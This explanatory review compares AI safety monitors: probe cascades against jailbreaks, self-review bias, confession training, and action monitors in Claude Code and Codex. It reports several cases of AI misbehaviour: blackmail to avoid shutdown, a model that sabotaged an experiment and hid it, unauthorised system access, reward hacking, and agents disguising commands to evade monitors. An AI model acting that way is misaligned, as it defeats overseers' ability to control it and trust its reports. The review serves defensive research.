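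| | Flash | Preferred probe | Simple probe, plain average | Simple probe, moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| Missed attacks that a model rewrote to avoid detection | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 14.2% |

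Long prompts were a severe problem for simple probes. The researchers hid attack requests in large amounts of code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. A probe that used a plain average missed nearly every attack. One that used a moving average caught them but flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts. It also had low miss rates on the other attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

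The preferred probe largely solved the problem without any long prompts in its training data. A probe trained on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much to train.

The preferred probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten to evade detection, and Flash missed 20.7%. Of the attacks the probe missed, Flash would check only those whose probe scores fell within the cascade's uncertain band. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

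The table also supports the argument that probes and language models make different mistakes. The preferred probe did better than Flash on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but worse on rewritten attacks and attacks spread over several turns. Running both on everything might catch many more attacks but would lose most of the saving.

### PGuard with a second guard

*PGuard* includes a small test that shows the first-stage limit. Alibaba's researchers added PGuard to a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights and sent anything PGuard flagged to YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard that reasons before giving a verdict. They tested this setup on jailbreak prompts and the model's answers to them.

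| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard alone | 95.16% | 95.16% | 95.16 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 90.77% | 95.16% | 92.91 |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 98.33% | 95.16% | 96.72 |

The gain came entirely from precision. The second guard removed false alarms but couldn't recover anything PGuard had missed, a limit the researchers call "intrinsic to any cascade". The percentages fit a test with as few as 62 harmful items. If there were 62, PGuard caught 59 of them and raised three false alarms, and the second guard cleared two of those.

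The equal recall figures also show that the two guards' misses were correlated. The cascade catches only what both guards flag, yet it caught as many harmful items as either guard alone, so both must have caught and missed exactly the same ones. There were probably very few misses, but the result is a warning that a separate guard doesn't necessarily catch what a built-in one misses.

PGuard flagged 0.215% of the model's answers to a set of ordinary harmless requests, and the second guard reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. The second guard read only the flagged answers, about one in 465, so it added almost nothing to the average compute per answer.

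### Auditing what the probe lets through

An operator could send a random sample of unflagged exchanges to the separate classifier. If the sampled share is a, the expected cost becomes

c1 + p × c2 + a × (1 − p) × c2

With the figures from the first example, auditing 1% of unflagged traffic adds about 0.24 percentage points, raising the total from about 1.5% to 1.7%. The audit can run after the conversation ends, so it needn't delay anyone.

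Auditing 1% of unflagged traffic barely changes how many harmful answers the system stops. If the probe flags 90% of harmful exchanges, the audit means the cascade could catch at most 90.1%. Auditing half the unflagged traffic would raise that limit to 95%, but would bring the total compute overhead to about 13%.

Audits are more useful for finding repeated misuse. Someone whose jailbreak always gets past the probe has a 63% chance of appearing in a 1% audit after 100 requests, and a 95% chance after 300. If the classifier recognises the problem, the operator can close the account and retrain the probe on the new attack. A small audit can therefore raise the limit over time, but it can't prevent the first harmful answers.

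An audit also lets the operator estimate how many harmful exchanges the probe misses. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day and the probe flags 5.5% of them. A 1% audit of the rest covers about 94,500 exchanges a day. If one unflagged exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the sample contains about one harmful exchange a day. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges would also raise about 95 false alarms a day, so the operator would need people or a more accurate model to sort through the flagged exchanges.

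The estimate also depends on the classifier's accuracy. In Alibaba's test, YuFeng-XGuard and PGuard missed the same items, so an audit of PGuard by YuFeng-XGuard would have found no misses. To find shared errors, an operator would need to send part of the sample to human experts or a very different model.

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor *PGuard* reports a random audit of unflagged traffic. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe calls the language model only when the probe is uncertain. Developers may run random audits without publishing the results, but outsiders then cannot tell how much harmful traffic the probes let through.

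## Models that review or report on their own actions

Self-monitoring, in which the same model acts and judges its own actions, can avoid the second check that a cascade needs for whatever its probe flags. A programmer might ask a coding agent to write a patch (a set of changes to a program) and then ask it whether the patch is safe to use. The agent has already read the files and filled its KV cache, so after a 50,000-token session, a 200-token question and verdict add 0.4% to the tokens the model processes. A second copy of the model that reread the session would double them.

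### How a conversation changes a verdict

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models rate an action differently when it appears as their own. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the same actions in different formats. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the "previous-turn" format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same-turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single message.

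Some tasks were real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness out of 10, and the benchmark's tests showed whether the patch worked. For other coding tasks, the researchers planted comments that seemed to come from the code's maintainers and encouraged unsafe code, such as database queries that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches that followed these comments, then asked for a risk rating and an approval decision on each. The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, and a simulated company where an AI assistant facing replacement could leak confidential documents.

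In the correctness test, the AUC (roughly the chance that the model rates a working patch above a failing one) was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

In one setting, self-review made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction, with the model rating its own action as riskier, were five to ten times rarer.

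Every model showed the bias in at least some tasks. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

The bias depended on the layout of the conversation, not on telling a model that it had written the code. In fresh conversations, a model's average risk rating typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the message in its own turn, and it was often much weaker or absent when the researchers put another model's code in that turn. A format that made every judge more generous would have affected the ratings of that code too.

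### Why tests on fixed examples overrate self-monitors

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of labelled actions that other models or people produced. Such a test can leave out the condition that causes most of the bias. In the correctness test, both self-review formats scored an AUC of 0.99 on another model's patches. A developer who saw only that result would have no reason to use a fresh context.

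The developer could also choose a bad threshold. Suppose the ratings of failing patches in the test set follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A monitor that blocks everything rated below 5.5 would catch about 95% of them. If the model then rates its own failing patches two points higher in real use, the monitor would catch only about 63%.

A realistic test therefore has to let the policy produce the actions it will judge, which means labelling new actions for every new policy. Fixed examples can still reveal some of the problem, since ratings shifted in the 200 prepared computer-use situations even though the models hadn't chosen the actions themselves.

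### What a fresh context repairs

Khullar and colleagues consider these failures relatively easy to avoid. The operator can copy the transcript and the proposed action into a new context and ask the same model for its verdict there, without training or hosting a second model. In the correctness test, this raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.99.

The reviewer can't reuse the policy's KV cache, but it may not need the whole session. If the patch and issue description total 5,000 tokens, reviewing them adds about 10% to the tokens in a 50,000-token session. However, this shorter input may leave out an early instruction, such as a ban on changing a particular file.

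A reviewer with a fresh context still has the policy's weights, and therefore many of its blind spots. Even in a fresh context, the models in *Verification Mirage* accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Khullar and colleagues also tested only short conversations, not agents that work through many steps and compress their transcripts along the way.

Removing labels such as "your previous answer" is a sensible further precaution, because labels can bias scores on subjective tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate the sets for qualities such as originality. The models wrote no prose, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style. The researchers paired sets that a judge had scored alike, then told the judge that each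 set was either its own or another language model's. Judges scored sets labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues regarded such differences as small because self-review in the same conversation changed ratings much more. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

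### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action differently depending on where it appears. A fresh context can therefore remove much of the self-attribution bias without removing self-preference.

Self-preference is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers therefore measure how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this still doesn't isolate self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

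To correct for this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how the vote changed. On a test of helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this kind of uncertainty accounted on average for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some judges were still clearly biased, including Gemma-2-9B, whose corrected figure was 22.9 points.

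The unlabelled part of the story experiment supports the same conclusion. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, but the overall effect disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave most sets nearly the same score.

Self-preference can still be large on code, even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests. For tests that a program had really failed, they calculated

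self-preference ratio = (rate of wrongly passing own code) ÷ (rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' code)

The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own can still be very accurate overall if most of the code comes from other models. An operator who used that judge only on code the judge wrote would get much worse results than its overall accuracy suggests.

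Part of GPT-5's ratio may come from difficulty, since the tests that a strong programmer fails are probably harder to judge. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but its size depends heavily on the task. On IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, no judge's ratio exceeded 1.5, and only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference there but didn't eliminate it.

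A missed fault does an operator the same damage whether the judge favours its own work or can't detect the fault. But the cause affects which remedy to choose. If the judge can't detect the fault, hiding the author's name won't help, and a second model will help only if it can detect what the first one missed.

### Confessions: one network with two rewards

A developer can also train a model to report its own misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's confessions method, which trains a model to write a separate confession after its main answer. The reward for the confession depends on its honesty, not on how well the model did the task.

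Suppose a policy can't solve a programming problem, so it writes code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. The trick earns 1 point if nobody notices, and an honest report of it earns 0.5. The table shows the total reward when an honest report cancels the 1 point and when the two rewards are separate.

| What the policy does | Admission cancels the answer's reward | Separate rewards |
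|---|---|---|
| Cheats and denies it | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Solves the problem and reports this truthfully | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When a model's answer and its confession are rewarded separately, a model that has cheated gets more reward by admitting it. But cheating and confessing gets as much reward as solving the problem, so the method reveals cheating without discouraging it. If developers penalize answers based on the confessions, the model again has a reason to lie. Developers can still use confessions to find and fix the faulty tests that made cheating possible.

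Confessions separate the incentives for the answer and the report, but the same weights produce both, and later training for the task can change the report as well as the answer. The method still needs an outside overseer during training to judge whether the confessions are honest. Because a confession comes after the answer, it can't by itself stop an action the policy has already taken.

Dietz and colleagues say the method misses few cases of misbehaviour. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) gives more detailed figures for a related technique, self-report fine-tuning. Li trained models on short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, wrongly about half the time, and then truthfully says whether it lied. This honesty carried over to a much more serious test, in which a model had secret instructions to pursue another goal. The original model lied when questioned, giving an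 F1 score of 0 for detecting the hidden goals. After training, the score was 0.98.

The training teaches the model the wrong answers along with the admissions. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the model made more factual mistakes on similar questions afterwards. A separate reporter could learn from the same examples without making the model it reports on less accurate.

Agents can also report misbehaviour while they are still running. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. They found that this worked better than outside monitors of similar ability that read only the agents' visible behaviour.

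Untrained agents are less dependable. In a case study from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and sabotaged it by replacing key values with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models made unauthorised changes but disclosed them. An operator who relies on self-reports should therefore ask specific questions after every task.

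### Whether a model has better access to its own reasons

Self-reports may also have an advantage unrelated to cost, because the model that took an action computed the activations that led to it, while an outsider who reads the transcript sees only the result. If a model adds a paragraph to please a grader, the text may look harmless, and the reason for it may be present only in the model's internals.

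This argument matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought. An outside monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more of what led to an action.

The self-attribution study is a partial test of the argument. A model judged its patch less accurately in the original conversation than in a fresh context, even though in the original conversation it could draw on its earlier activations as well as the patch. But anyone can check whether a patch works by running the tests, so knowing why the model wrote it helps little. A better test would be to ask the model about something that outsiders can't see.

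Dietz and colleagues ran such a test on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's invented preferences, such as one for mentioning countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added an adapter that stays off while the model answers. The software then turns the adapter on and prompts the model to review its answer honestly, and later removes the review from the conversation. Training the adapter can't change the model's answers, because the adapter is always off when the model writes them.

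None of the adapter's training examples contained the invented preferences. The table shows how well different reviewers did on answers that exploited these preferences and on clean answers.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The policy with the adapter, rereading the conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
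| The policy with the adapter, reusing the KV cache | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| The same, with the adapter trained on this policy's own answers | 96.6% | 78.0% |

The written reviews are the best evidence for special access. In some, the reviewer named an invented preference and explained that the model had included a detail because its reward model scored such details highly. An outsider could not have known that from a single answer.

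The gap between 46.1% and 96.6% overstates the value of that access, because the ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary Llama the same kind of adapter. The adapted model could also list many of its invented preferences in an empty conversation, with no answer to review. This suggests that much of its advantage came from knowledge stored in its weights rather than from remembering why it wrote a particular answer. If so, a copy of the policy with the adapter could also use that knowledge in a fresh context.

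Reusing the KV cache used the least computation but was also the least accurate option, reducing average accuracy from 96% to between 85% and 87%. Without reusing the cache, the model has to process the conversation again with the adapter on, which takes about as much computation as a fresh copy would.

Access doesn't help when the policy has no internal record of a problem. The adapter was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them, perhaps because the policy doesn't represent an invented number as false. Models can also fail to report influences they have access to. Dietz and colleagues cite research in which hints influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but the model mentioned them only 25% of the time.

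An attacker can target the reviewer too. In one set of tests, an automated tool needed an average of four attempts to make the adapter approve a harmful answer. Adding the words "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review instruction stopped the attacks on a Qwen model for at least 50 attempts, but changes to the instruction made no difference to a Gemma model. A policy's reports about its own motives may be useful evidence, but it is risky to rely on them to decide whether an action goes ahead.

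### Trained behaviour with no check at run time

In the most complete merger of overseer and model, nothing reviews the model's actions. Developers train the model to behave well and rely on it to restrain itself. This avoids the cost and delay of a separate check, but it is safe only if good behaviour carries over to situations the training didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models did badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in the three dilemmas.

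| Extra training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with careful ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Examples of the right action helped much less than examples that also explained the reasons for it. The advice examples were the most efficient, even though they were only conversations with a user who faced a dilemma, and the test put the AI itself in a dilemma and gave it tools. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer in these examples to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

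In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

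Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result doesn't guarantee safety in other situations, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. A 0% score also can't rule out rare failures, and without a run-time check nothing would flag them.

Researchers at Anthropic have reached different conclusions about how far this training carries over. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used,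 in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These findings are compatible. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could keep adjusting the training until the scores improved. Developers can't do that with a failure nobody has thought to test for. Lindsey's team is working on methods that read a model's activations to catch misbehaviour during training and deployment, which would add a check on the trained behaviour.

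Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

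Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that trained restraint can fail on real systems, outside the fictional dilemmas that developers use to measure it. They don't indicate how often it would fail in ordinary use, because the models were doing cybersecurity exercises.

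## Separate monitors for AI agents in commercial use

Anthropic and OpenAI train their coding agents to show restraint, and also run a separate monitor that can block a command before it takes effect. They keep the monitor affordable mainly by not reviewing actions that can do little harm.

### Human approval as the baseline

These monitors replace human approval. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran most commands or changed a file, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they examine plans more closely than individual commands.

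Many people also avoided the permission requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A monitor can therefore make an agent safer even if it is worse than a careful reviewer, because people often weren't reviewing the agent's actions carefully before.

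### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that it might slightly increase token use, cost and delay. The design limits all three by sending each action through a series of checks:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, are on a fixed allowlist and run at once. Users can add narrow rules of their own, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the monitor.
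2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, since the user can inspect them later through version control, which records every change.
3. The remaining actions go to the monitor. They include shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The monitor answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the answer is to block, the same model receives the same prompt with a new final instruction and reasons in writing before it decides.
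5. If the monitor still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

The one-token filter saves time because models write much more slowly than they read. In the earlier hardware example, a one-token verdict took about 50 milliseconds, and 200 tokens of reasoning added about 2.55 seconds. If 8.5% of actions need the reasoning, the average review takes

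0.05 + 0.085 × 2.55 ≈ 0.27 seconds

or about a tenth of the time needed to reason about every action. The reasoning stage can also reuse the cached prompt from the filter, because only the last instruction differs.

This is a cascade, but both stages use the same model and evidence, so the reasoning stage is a more careful check of the action but not an independent one.

### Why the monitor reads so little

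Auto mode removes the agent's explanations from the transcript because they could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the files were certainly its own.

The software also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation". The monitor never reads the file, but it can still block the agent's attempt to send the passwords, since the user didn't ask for that.

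In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that also received the explanations and tool results did worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A monitor that read only the commands missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic compromised by giving the monitor both user messages and commands.

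Without this evidence, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

The agent still reads tool results, so auto mode adds a probe that scans them first and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. A planted instruction has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to issue a command that a monitor approves without having read the instruction.

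Auto mode needs another check when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The delegated task appears as the user's message in the second agent's conversation, so even an unauthorised task would look approved. The monitor therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work.

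### Results at launch

Anthropic ran three tests of its own before launch. The first used harmless actions from employees' real use of Claude Code. The second used overeager actions that an employee had refused, or that someone had flagged later, in real sessions. The third used data leaks that Anthropic generated artificially and often disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
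|---|---|---|---|
| One-token filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but it also caused most of the missed overeager actions. The filter alone missed 6.6% of all overeager actions, and the reasoning stage released another 10% that the filter had caught. An operator who cared more about safety than interruptions might prefer to send some of those cases to a person.

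The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared project's history. The monitor would treat the request as permission, although the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the monitor's instructions, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

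Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks. It was arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed each command.

### The evidence for making it the default

By August, Anthropic had more evidence about what people do when an agent asks for permission. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

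The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed level.

The testers' mistakes were only weakly correlated with the monitor's. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, which leaves 110 that both missed. By the joint-miss formula, the correlation between their misses was about 0.09, much lower than the correlation between leading language models on tests of judging chatbot answers. But a second reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands adds little, even if its mistakes are independent of the first's. The testers would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

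The testers had no personal stake in the code, so the owner of a live database might read more carefully than they did. The study therefore supports auto mode as a replacement for routine approval clicks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

#### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot with Anthropic, then shared the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the monitor mainly by giving it more facts about the project, such as whether an upload's destination was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

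Apollo then tested the monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure may overstate the improvement because Anthropic had studied some of the attacks, but the new version also did better on the unseen ones. Anthropic didn't state in its announcement who paid for the pilot.

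Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode's monitor, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when permission checks, including the monitor, were turned off.

The same test gives better evidence for a separate monitor in OpenAI's product. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) when Codex had full access, and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) with OpenAI's monitor, Auto-review. The comparison between the two companies needs more caution because Anthropic commissioned it, the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI soon released a new version of Auto-review.

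#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

### When the command doesn't reveal the harm

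An independent test found a much smaller benefit. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary programming request could lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran without an approval step. The researchers ran Claude Code with other companies' models (GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor), so the figures don't measure Anthropic's models. The run without approval also used different agent software.

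The main problem was missing evidence. A programmer might ask an agent to remove old build files and recompile, which takes the command `make clean && make`. Depending on the project's build instructions, this command could delete only temporary files or the source code as well. A monitor that reads only the conversation and the command can't tell which will happen.

Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that runs each command before the monitor decides. It works in four steps:

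1. The software saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent.
3. The monitor receives a short report of the effects, including changed files, attempts to connect to the network and any reading of passwords.
4. If the monitor approves, the software keeps the result. If it doesn't, the software restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

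The researchers then replaced Claude Code's built-in monitor with Caper, keeping the same agent and monitor model. The share of harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the original tasks. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Making the monitor stricter could not have achieved this. In the researchers' own agent software, giving the effects report to a monitor that already read the full conversation cut the share of harmless commands it blocked from 61.8% to 1.0% in matched versions of the hidden-harm tasks. The typical review still took about three seconds, and the average cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

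The study also tested a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it decide whether to undo them. With this system, 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, five times as many as with Caper in Claude Code. On the original tasks, the figure was 21.2%, slightly worse than the 19.7% with no approval step. The researchers explain that undoing a command can't recall a password the command has already sent out.

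Caper has limits. A harmful tool could detect the test run and delay its harmful actions until later, and many real tasks need the network. But the experiment held the models constant and changed only the evidence and when the monitor received it. An operator may therefore gain more by improving what a monitor can check than by replacing its model.

### Who pays, and which model does the reviewing

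In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the monitor's tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so most subscribers no longer save money by turning the monitor off. Anthropic still has to supply the computation. On Enterprise plans and developer accounts, separate calls to the monitor still count towards a customer's usage, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*.

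The default monitor now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. If that model isn't available, the monitor usually runs on whichever model the agent is using, so the agent and monitor have identical weights. Users of the latest versions can choose the monitor's model.

Anthropic has started to remove the separate calls too. In many sessions, its servers now review actions as part of the requests that Claude Code already sends to run the agent. This saves a round trip without requiring the agent and monitor to share weights or context. If the server is reviewing a session and returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code doesn't run it, so the system fails closed, unlike Microsoft's content filter.

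A separate context can also lose information. If a user tells the agent not to publish any code, the monitor treats this as a reason to block publishing. But it finds the instruction by rereading the transcript, and long sessions are periodically shortened to save space. If shortening removes the instruction, the monitor can no longer enforce it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule, which doesn't depend on a model's reading of the conversation.

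### OpenAI's two kinds of monitor

OpenAI's Codex reduces the number of reviews by using a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach. The agent works freely inside it. When a command needs access outside the sandbox, Auto-review passes the request to a separate agent for a decision.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

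They keep the agent and the reviewer separate because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval request as an obstacle. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve. In April 2026, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to use little reasoning.

Auto-review reads more than Anthropic's monitor does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the agent's visible messages and tool results among the reviewer's evidence, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but it can also encounter a persuasive explanation or planted instruction. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

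In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering, though OpenAI considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. Auto-review's results can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17% miss rate, which comes from real overeager actions.

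#### Review after the session

OpenAI uses a different monitor for its employees' coding agents. In March 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed 99.9% of these agents' traffic after the sessions ended. The monitor reads the whole record, including the agent's chain of thought, and sends more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It has found agents disguising commands to get past monitors and calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions.

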